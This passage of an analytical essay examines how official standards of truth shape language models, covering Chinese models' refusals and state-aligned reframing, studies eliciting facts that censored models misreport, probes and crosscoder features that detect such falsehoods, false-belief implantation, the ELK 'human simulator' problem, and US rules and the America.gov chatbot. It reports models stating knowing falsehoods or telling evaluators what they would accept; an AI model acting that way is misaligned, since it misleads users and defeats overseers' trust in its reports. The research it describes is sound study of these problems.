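The measure combines errors that matter differently for honesty. One Chinese model, asked about internet censorship, responded that the government manages the internet lawfully and keeps it clean, without mentioning the system that blocks foreign sites. This omission could misinform a reader even if each sentence were defensible. A model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng disputed the question, responding that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. Another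 answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This is plainly false, and it also differs from the position of Chinese officials, who called Liu a criminal. The model may have made up a biography because its training left it with little information about him.

Omission is also weak evidence of censorship unless other models do better. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether image-reading models conveyed the expected facts about a picture and got their other facts right. About 85% of answers failed. The two non-Chinese models failed more often than the Chinese ones, mostly because they left things out. A small model that doesn't recognise a photograph of a dissident can't report why the person matters.

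### Reframing

Yang and colleagues tested seven Chinese and two non-Chinese models with 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests. They collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. Two language models judged whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's narrative, and the researchers counted refusals separately. Some answers described tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade", a detention facility as a vocational training centre and the flag of the Republic of China as a flag of "Taiwan Province".

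The most striking result concerns four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Refused (%) | Advanced the official narrative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 |

Anyone who counted only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become more open. Searching for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the reframed answers. Reframed answers are also harder for users to notice, because a fluent paragraph about a training centre, unlike a refusal, gives them no reason to look elsewhere.

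One would expect this pattern from rules that penalise refusals as well as forbidden content, but the study can't show that the rules caused it. The models also differ in size and design, and there are only four data points. Four points can occur in 24 orders, so a steady rise or fall would occur by chance with probability 2/24, or about 8%. Refusals also went up again in the latest generation.

The measurement is also less certain than a count of refusals. Human experts often disagreed about whether an answer advanced the official narrative. Judged against the experts' majority view, the main judge was usually right when it flagged an answer, but it caught only 44% of the cases they identified, so the true rates may be higher. Chinese models reframed more often than the others overall, 12.9% against 4.0%, and the gap was much wider on sensitive images than on harmless ones. However, the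 second judge found a smaller overall gap, and the overall difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Language had a clearer effect. Every model, including the American and French ones, gave more state-aligned answers in Chinese, perhaps partly because state media make up some of the Chinese text that models learn from.

Reframing can spread to questions that are not about China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Such an answer may contain nothing false about Australia because it hardly discusses Australia. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek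 in about a quarter. Another language model scored these answers, and CEIAS asked each question only once per language, so small differences between models mean little.

### Differences between models, languages and hosts

Chinese models differ too much for a single figure to describe them. In English, GLM 5.2 wrote posts critical of China about as readily as Google's models did, while DeepSeek V4 Flash usually would not. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models portray political figures and also found a divide between Chinese models made for international users and those made for domestic users.

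But testing only in English can make a model look better than it is. On its ten most sensitive topics, CEIAS found that GLM-5, an earlier version, inserted substantial Chinese content into 8% of its answers in English and 62% in Mandarin. The figure for Kimi rose from 41% to 83%, while Qwen's stayed at about 14%. How models fail to comply can also depend on the language. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of their Chinese answers and about 2% of their English ones.

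Results also depend on whether the restriction is in a separate filter or in the model itself. A company that hosts a model can filter prompts before they reach it. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in *InfoOps Bench* this way. Running a downloaded copy avoids that kind of filter, but not what training has put into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. CEIAS cites *R1dacted*, a 2025 study that ran DeepSeek-R1 locally and still found censorship. Yang and colleagues also tested models whose weights anyone can download, so the reframing they found could carry over into products built on those models anywhere.

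This makes it hard to know exactly what some audits tested. CEIAS accessed the models it tested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions or run altered versions. Its results show what users of that service might see, but not whether the models' weights are the cause.

### The case for an official standard

The aims in the Interim Measures, which include protecting national security, the public interest and social stability, suggest an argument along these lines:

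1. False or inflammatory answers from a widely used model could cause panic or unrest.
2. A state has the right to decide what services may tell the public in its territory.
3. Companies bear legal responsibility for what their models produce, so they need a standard they can know in advance.
4. People should get the same answer whichever model they ask.
5. Therefore, models should treat the government's position as correct.

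The worry about stability is reasonable in some cases. After an earthquake, a false report that a dam has burst could send thousands of people onto damaged roads, and it helps if every service repeats the same evacuation order. But a true report can also cause unrest. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, defended restrictions on press coverage as a way to prevent false information and "unnecessary social panic". In 2009 more than 600 children living near a smelter there tested positive for excessive lead, so their parents had good reason to be alarmed. At most, the risk of unrest justifies withholding or delaying a claim. It gives no reason to think the claim is false, or to train a model to assert the opposite.

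Sovereignty lets a government license services, block foreign ones and punish companies that break its laws, and many people would accept that a country should not leave these decisions to firms in California. But the authority to make these decisions does not make a government's reports accurate. China says four of its soldiers died in the 2020 clash with India, while an Indian minister claimed at least 40 did. Both governments are sovereign, but their counts can't both be right. The sovereignty argument also applies only within a state's own territory, whereas downloadable models take China's standard to users whom Beijing has no claim to govern.

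An official position can tell companies what the law expects of them when it is public and specific, as with the date on which a law takes effect. China's list of risks is much vaguer. Nobody can look up everything that harms the nation's image, so companies write their own keyword lists and test questions, and they risk more by allowing too much than by blocking too much. This could explain why Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise the government that involved no organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that completed the task recognised that 95% involved no organising, so they could draw the distinction even though they didn't act on it. Training data or a general tendency to refuse sensitive topics might also have contributed to the refusals.

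Giving everyone the same answer has advantages for facts that the state itself creates, such as tax rates and school holidays. On contested subjects, the rules have not produced uniformity. Chinese models differ widely from one another, and the same model sometimes gives a different answer in another language. If they all agreed, an official error would reach everyone at once, and users could no longer discover it by comparing models. Official positions also change. In 1968 the Party expelled Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, as a "renegade, traitor and scab". In 1980, more than ten years after his death, it cleared him of the charges. A model that followed the official position would have called him a traitor in 1979 and a great revolutionary a year later, although nothing he had done had changed.

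## Whether a model trained on an official version still knows otherwise

As the Indian example showed, rewarding a model for repeating a false official figure doesn't determine whether the model comes to believe it. The model is dishonest if it repeats the figure without believing it, but honest and mistaken if it does believe it.

A dishonest model and a mistaken one give the same answer, so a user can't tell them apart. The difference matters to anyone who wants to undo the training, because the dishonest model already contains the right answer, while the mistaken one has to learn it. Sometimes neither description fits. For example, the model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist may have had no belief about him.

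### What counts as believing

Researchers can't look up a model's beliefs, so they infer them. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement the model believes to be false. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence for the belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model answers differently once an incentive to misstate it disappears, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

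A belief should also affect more than one answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented a false claim as fact. They then looked for three signs of belief: the model uses the claim in other reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents things it knows. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that merely repeated this claim would probably still use 350°F when writing code for a smart oven, or ignore the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

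For most claims, the false belief passed these tests. Models used it in related tasks and defended it when a second model pointed out contradictions. When the researchers put the claim in the model's instructions instead of training it in, the model acted on it but often gave it up when challenged. Results were mixed for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to think that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can't assume a model believes whatever they trained it on.

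An official death toll is much more plausible than a new law of gravity, so a model trained on enough state media could well come to believe it. If a model is instead rewarded for giving approved answers, its behaviour afterwards is weaker evidence of what it believes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to treat any claim in a marked part of its instructions as true. The model often revealed that it was following instructions by mentioning them, so they rewarded it for acting on the claim without mentioning the instructions. It then behaved more as if it believed the claims, but they warned that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. The model's internal activity showed little sign that it was treating the claims as false, which is better evidence of belief than the behaviour they had rewarded.

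### What censored models could still tell

Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) investigates the concern that these models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Chinese models offer a more natural test, because nobody created their false statements for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested how much these models know about subjects they misreport.

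The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics, including the Great Leap Forward, Falun Gong and Xinjiang. They selected 100 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately, and kept 90 for the main test. To establish the true answers, they had GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, answer each question 20 times. They split its answers into separate facts, discarded any that appeared fewer than three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts, including that people remember the 1989 protests with candles and the image of "Tank Man".

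Each Chinese model then answered every question ten times. A fact counted as stated if the model got it right more often than it contradicted it. The researchers repeated the test with methods meant to bring out more honest answers, which changed how they presented the question or briefly trained the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The table compares ordinary questioning with the method that brought out the most facts from each model:

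| Model | Stated, ordinarily (%) | Stated, best method (%) | Contradicted, ordinarily (%) | Contradicted, best method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.9 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5 | 73.2 | 43.8 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 30.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 32.2 | 7.2 |

None of the methods used material about the sensitive topics, so the additional facts must have come from the models. Lucky guesses might explain a few, such as the candles, but hardly a rise from 26% to 92%.

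These figures also give a minimum for how often a model contradicted a fact it could have stated correctly. DeepSeek-R1 ordinarily contradicted 24.8% of the facts, but with the best method it failed to state just 8.0% of them. Even if it had ordinarily contradicted all of that 8.0%, it could still state the other 16.8%, which is about two thirds of the facts it contradicted. For Qwen3-VL-8B the same calculation gives a minimum of about 39%, so a much larger share of its contradictions could be real mistakes.

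The results don't show how much Chinese models know about censored subjects in general, because the researchers preferred questions that sometimes got a true answer over ones the models always refused. That favours subjects the models know about. The researchers also used whatever two American models agreed on as the answer key. Relying on those two models probably matters little for the events of 1989, which are well documented independently, but it could matter for Taiwan.

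A model might also be able to give an account without believing it, as an atheist can explain the doctrine of the Trinity. So it helps to know which account the model treats as true.

### Detecting the lies

Casademunt and colleagues showed the two smaller Qwen3 models their own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether the answers were accurate. They scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false answers caught and the share of true answers passed, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 86% and Qwen3-VL-8B 83%, compared with 92% and 96% when GPT-4.1-mini judged the same answers. The models could usually recognise their own falsehoods, which suggests that they didn't fully believe the official version. But the test left out partly right answers, so it was easier than judging everything the models wrote.

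Asking for a confession worked less well. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, it reported a problem with 21% of its false answers and 52% of its true ones, so a confession was evidence that the answer was true.

Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Probes trained on unrelated material scored 71% and 83% in the same study. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used a much larger training set and tested their probes on the same 90 questions. On every model except the smallest, the probes ranked a false answer above a true one at least 98% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used only clear cases, which another language model had rated almost certainly false or almost certainly true.

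High probe scores can also be meaningless. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to separate politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and they scored 100% on all nine models. But in a check on one model, they also scored 100% after Frank shuffled the labels at random. With 48 questions and thousands of numbers describing each, a classifier can nearly always find some dividing line. Only its performance on new examples is informative, and the probes for false answers had to pass that kind of test.

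### A feature tied to the Party's positions

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used a crosscoder, which breaks the activity of two models into features and shows which features only one of them has. A feature is a pattern that often corresponds to a subject or a habit of speech. They found a feature in Qwen tied to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

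They then strengthened or weakened this feature while the model was answering. The unaltered model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce something like propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Ratings of its answers to 30 prompts moved in the same directions, and the text stayed coherent. Altering the feature had almost no effect in Llama, but Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening that feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

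Weakening a feature doesn't add facts about 1989, so the model must already have had them. The experiment doesn't show how the feature arose, and Jiralerspong and Bricken made no claim about that. It could have come from training on approved answers, or from state media in the text the model first learned from. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model was built on Qwen3-8B, so the finding is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

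Frank got a very different result from Qwen3-8B by removing the internal signal that distinguished politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones. Of 96 answers, 39% then described the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. The crosscoder result suggests that the same model had some of the facts, so these errors may not reflect ignorance. According to Frank, the signal was entangled with factual knowledge, so removing it damaged that knowledge.

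Frank reported that three other models answered accurately after the same treatment. The improvement was small, though. In hand-checked samples of 32 answers, 15 were accurate before the treatment and 17 after. GLM-Z1 provides a simpler and more convincing comparison, since it answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese.

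### Saying what the evaluator would accept

Researchers worried about this gap between knowledge and answers before they had much evidence of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a security camera will show after any series of actions. If a thief tampers with the camera, the footage may still show the diamond, but the system can predict that footage correctly only if it has registered the tampering. Its owners want to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

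They could train it to answer using simple cases where people know what happened. But two different ways of answering would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts what the system knows into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person watching the footage would reach. The two agree whenever people can see what is going on, and differ only when the footage misleads everyone. If the people labeling the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistake.

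Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside mistakes in the training labels, since the problem is hard even with perfect labels. An official answer key contains such mistakes wherever the official position is false. Suppose a key has 1,000 questions and the official position is false on 20 of them. A model that knows every correct answer and reports it scores 980, while a model that works out what the authority would accept and answers accordingly scores 1,000.

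A model could also score 1,000 by coming to believe the 20 false claims. But those beliefs would have to fit with everything else it knows, such as how many deaths India registered each year, whereas predicting the health ministry's answer only requires knowing how the ministry talks. Prediction may therefore be easier to learn, although that is a conjecture. A model that had acquired the 20 false beliefs might still be truthful about other subjects, while one that had learned to predict the authority could give the official version even on subjects it was never trained on.

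There is still no general way to make training produce the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that its contest drew 197 proposals and that the organisers found a possible failure for every main approach. One approach was to reward answers that vary with what is really happening, but a model could satisfy this by varying its answers at random. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They too say that one natural way for a system to generalise from its training is to give answers that humans would judge true instead of honest ones.

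Outsiders can often check a government's claims against other records, which makes the official case easier in this respect than the diamond story, where no person can see the truth. Researchers used such checks to measure what the Chinese models were leaving out. A trainer who uses only the official answer key gives up this advantage.

### If the true account was never in the training data

The Chinese models in these experiments had evidently learned the true account of many events. But China's rules require companies to filter their training text. If a filter removed every trace of an event, the model would not be lying when it repeated the official version, and no method of questioning could bring out facts it had never learned.

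It would be hard to tell from outside whether the model still knows otherwise. If a method elicits a fact, the model knew it, but if every method fails, the model may not know the fact or the methods may be too weak. Even with the best method, Qwen3-VL-8B never mentioned 6.6% of the reference facts, and the results don't show whether it lacked those facts or the methods failed to elicit them.

Looking inside the model may not settle the question either. Some of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted concerned events after the model's original training text ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, so nothing the model had read contradicted them. The researchers trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and these detected most of the false claims but none about later events. A lie detector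 would probably classify such a model as honest, and that would be correct. However, the experiment further trained a finished model on false documents rather than training one from the start on censored text.

Filtering also tends to leave related evidence in the training data. A model trained without the WHO's estimate for India might still have been trained on the number of deaths the country registered in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and could infer that the official toll was too low. Someone might have to point it to those figures, though. When Slocum and colleagues had a model reason for longer about its implanted beliefs and look for contradictions, it rarely revised those beliefs.

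## The official position as the standard: United States federal rules and America.gov

A 2025 executive order sets a standard of truth for the language models that federal agencies buy, though no US law requires a model to repeat the government's account of events. In September 2026 the government launched a public chatbot that answers only from official sources. Between the order and the launch, the health secretary had an official page on vaccines rewritten to cast doubt on a well-supported scientific finding. Anyone training a model to follow official sources would have had to decide how to handle that page.

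### What the order and the memorandum require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) for distorting what models produce. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers.

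The order tells agencies to buy only language models that developers have built under two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They must acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- Ideological neutrality: models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

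The first principle doesn't make government statements the standard of truth. It is closer to a weight-of-evidence standard, and its requirement that models admit uncertainty resembles what Evans and colleagues proposed for controversial questions. But it doesn't define which information counts as reliable.

The order binds agencies directly and companies only through their contracts. It advises caution in regulating how models on the private market work. A company can therefore offer the public a model that violates both principles, as long as it doesn't sell that model to an agency.

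The Office of Management and Budget issued detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). This memorandum, also called M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers any language model an agency buys, for any use. It exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences, though the office encourages agencies to check both. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

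Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its test results, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, and which outputs the filters block. It can also ask for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, and especially for any instructions about incomplete or contradictory information. It can also ask about any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. An agency considering a Chinese model could use this to find out about changes made for Beijing's content rules.

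Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a clause for new contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase, and for existing ones where practicable. For now, the letter excludes the contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. Vendors must test their models for political bias, check every year that they still comply, and give notice before changing training data or filters in ways likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. If the government "reasonably determines" that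 a vendor has materially failed to comply, it can demand a plan to correct the problem. If that doesn't work, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract.

### Who decides whether an answer complies

Under this clause, the customer makes the initial decision. A contractor can challenge it before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims, and the word "reasonably" gives a judge a basis for review. But the order and the memorandum don't list correct answers or provide a procedure for settling factual disputes.

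Such a dispute is likely where truth and neutrality conflict. The Energy Department defines neutrality more broadly than the order does, since a model's default answers must not favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Suppose a user asks whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 presidential election. The accurate answer is no, but that disfavours the viewpoint of a president who says it did. Whether an official accepts the answer could depend on whether they put truth-seeking or neutrality first.

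The recommended tests don't resolve this. One of them, the prompt pair, compares a model's answers to matching questions about two political sides. It can reveal bias, as when a model writes a poem praising one party's candidate but won't write one for the other. For factual claims, though, equal treatment can be a mistake. A model that discussed "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" at the same length and in the same tone would look balanced but mislead its users.

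There is still a reasonable case for the order. Any large buyer has to set some standard, and a government has good reason to refuse a system that invents the appearance of historical figures when asked to depict them accurately. The order directs the budget office to avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways. It also lets vendors be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Officials can enforce this kind of disclosure rule without deciding which side of a political argument is right.

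Critics can point out that the order itself takes sides. It treats the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, which it says displaces truth. But how far unconscious bias affects hiring, for example, is an empirical question, and a model can't describe the research on it without using the concept. A vendor worried about its contract may prefer a model that avoids the subject. The budget office's decision to drop "such as DEI" reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the order remains the basis for the memorandum.

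In a commentary for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan discussed a later draft order that also made truth the main aim of federal AI policy. Zweifel-Keegan doubted that general-purpose models could meet any single standard of truthfulness, and argued that a model's output becomes true only if people govern it with truth as their aim. It therefore matters who those people are, because an agency run by scientists and one run by political appointees could apply the same two principles and reach opposite conclusions.

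### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, stated that researchers had found no links between vaccine ingredients and autism. New text posted on 19 November included the sentence "'Vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim" and an accusation that health authorities had ignored studies that support a link.

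CDC officials told reporters that political appointees at the health department had devised the change without input from the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Earlier changes had gone through the agency's specialists. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had personally ordered the new text.

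The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the official page, with an asterisk, even though the page's text rejected that claim. According to a note at the bottom, the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who had backed Kennedy's confirmation.

Andrew Nixon, the department's communications director, defended the change, saying it brought the website into line with "gold standard science". He argued that "studies to date have not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that health agencies had ignored or dismissed research suggesting how vaccines might cause autism.

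Scientific bodies rejected this. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries had found no link. The theory goes back to a 1998 paper on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which its journal retracted and investigators found to be fraudulent. In Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*, the epidemiologist Brian Lee predicted that the public would struggle to trust anything from the CDC after this.

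### What a null result can show

The department was right that studies have not ruled out every possible link. No study could, because even one that finds no effect can't distinguish very small effects from zero. It is more useful to ask how large an effect the studies could have missed.

One of the studies that Scientific American mentioned, from 2019, followed 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Children who had the MMR vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), so the data fit anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so a 2% higher rate would mean about two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated children.

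A larger effect would fit the same figures badly. On a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a standard error of about 0.047 (ln(1.02/0.85) ÷ 3.92). If the vaccine really raised the rate by 10%, the study's estimate would be about 3.6 standard errors too low ((ln 1.10 − ln 0.93) ÷ 0.047). Chance would produce a result that low in fewer than one study in 5,000. This assumes that no other difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated children hid the effect, which is one reason to want many studies from different countries.

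Studies would miss a very small effect. If the vaccine caused autism in one child in 100,000, the ratio would be about 1.001, which no realistic study could distinguish from 1. So "not definitively ruled out" is true of vaccines, but it is also true of tap water, and another 40 studies wouldn't change that. The blogger Pezzulo (2026), in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*, applied the same reasoning to the claim that she did not ride Godzilla to a supermarket during the Trojan War. The case for vaccines is stronger than that, because researchers have looked for the effect in millions of children and would very probably have found a large one.

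The department's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premise. A claim is evidence-based if good evidence supports it, which doesn't require ruling out every alternative. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, accepted that a study can't prove there is no causal effect, but still considered the question answered because so many studies had looked for one.

The new text is more defensible when it refers to infant vaccines in particular. Children get the MMR vaccine at about 12 months, and researchers have studied it much more than the vaccines babies receive earlier. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine inadequate to accept or reject a link with autism. Finding no link for one vaccine doesn't necessarily rule one out for another, but a lack of direct studies isn't evidence of a link, and later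 research has added some evidence against one. In 2025 Danish researchers who had followed about 1.2 million children reported that those who received more aluminium, an ingredient in several infant vaccines, had no higher rate of autism. A well-calibrated answer would be most confident about the MMR vaccine but still state that the evidence as a whole points to no link.

### How the new wording affected readers

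A statement can be literally true and still leave people with a false belief. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested how the CDC's wording affected 2,989 US adults. *Words matter*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reports that one group read the old text, a second read the new text and a third read neither. All three groups then rated statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

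People who had read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier and were less inclined to get recommended ones. They also trusted the CDC less and showed more conspiratorial thinking. The effect was similar across political views. The survey measured intentions, and actual vaccination rates may change less. Still, the results suggest that many readers took "not ruled out" as a warning, and so got a less accurate view of the risk than readers of the old page.

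In July 2026 the CDC changed its autism statement again, and Cassidy agreed to support the administration's nominee to lead the agency. But the page still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based, Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*. Kennedy had meanwhile begun his own search for the causes of autism. By August it had found no evidence that vaccines were a cause, according to Seitz and Armour (2026) in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*. Trump still blamed vaccines for rising autism rates that month, when he ordered changes to childhood vaccination.

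A model that treated the CDC as the authority on vaccines would have had to change its answer about vaccines and autism in November 2025, when the agency revised its text. The Department of Health and Human Services justified the new text by citing research it considered neglected, and announced no new finding about autism.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that helps people find federal services and information. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and promises "simple answers only from official government sources".

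Some of the America.gov chatbot's first answers contradicted President Trump. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that the chatbot found no official support for the claim that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 election result. Asked about climate change, which Trump has called a "hoax", it said that federal climate pages attribute recent warming largely to human greenhouse gas emissions. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, got similar results on economic claims. Trump had recently said that grocery prices had "come way down", but the chatbot cited official price data showing that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025.

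Within hours, the answers began to change:

| Time | What users reported |
|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Answers on the 2020 election, climate change and grocery prices |
| While Trump was still speaking at the launch | Refusals of "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a jury had convicted him |
| That afternoon | A refusal of the question about grocery prices |
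| That evening | Answers to such questions again |
| 30 September, morning | Refusals for some users on the 2020 election, answers for others |
| Later that day | Answers again for at least one reporter who had met refusals |

The refusals were inconsistent in subject as well as timing. On 30 September the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but used official data to reject Trump's claim that the country had its "worst inflation" ever under Joe Biden, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

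The White House did not explain any of this, saying only that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) gives some possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, said a question may fall so close to the line between factual and political that the model answers it one time and refuses the next. The line may also differ between Gemini and Grok. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that chance might be responsible, but that the restrictions could also reflect what the president or his party wanted.

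Legum described the chatbot as censored, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone deliberately stopped these answers. Refusals that began during the launch event would fit a change of instructions, while different answers for different users on the same morning look more like chance. A single change could still explain both, because America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours and the change could reach users at different times.

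Whatever the cause of the refusals, a rule of answering from official sources doesn't explain them. When Lotz asked who had won in 2020, the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". Yet there was an official answer. The states had certified their votes, Congress had counted them, and the federal government's own records list 306 electoral votes for Biden and 232 for Trump.

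Executive Order 14319 does little to help someone find out why. It sets requirements for the companies that supply models, but an agency can add its own instructions to a model that complies. The memorandum lets an agency ask a vendor for its system prompt, but gives the public no similar right to see the agency's. The chatbot declined to share its instructions when Lotz asked about them, and the General Services Administration did not immediately respond to a request for information about its restrictions.

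Another problem with limiting the chatbot to official sources is that it can summarise an agency's health pages perfectly and still repeat their errors, because it has nothing else to check them against. For CBS News, the physician and epidemiologist Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) found that it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

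On the day of the launch, Health Secretary Kennedy told a conference that AI would let Americans "fact check their own medical advice" and end domination by officials who tell them to trust the experts. The cancer specialist Zeke Emanuel replied that AI draws on the medical literature, so what it gives people is medical expertise. Perrone (2026) reported the exchange in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*. Emanuel's description fits a general chatbot trained on medical research better than America.gov. People checking Kennedy's claims would learn less from America.gov because it cites mainly his own agencies.

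The next version, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete forms and applications through the site, including those for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

### When official sources disagree

"Follow the official source" gives a single answer only if the government has a single position. The US government often has more than one:

| Question | One official source | Another official source |
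|---|---|---|
| Did fraud decide the 2020 election? | Federal assessments found no fraud on that scale | The president says it did |
| Is climate change real? | Federal climate pages describe warming and its causes | The president has called it a hoax |
| Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | Official price data show that they have not | The president says they have |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | The heading on the CDC's page in November 2025 said they do not | The text under it called that claim not evidence-based |
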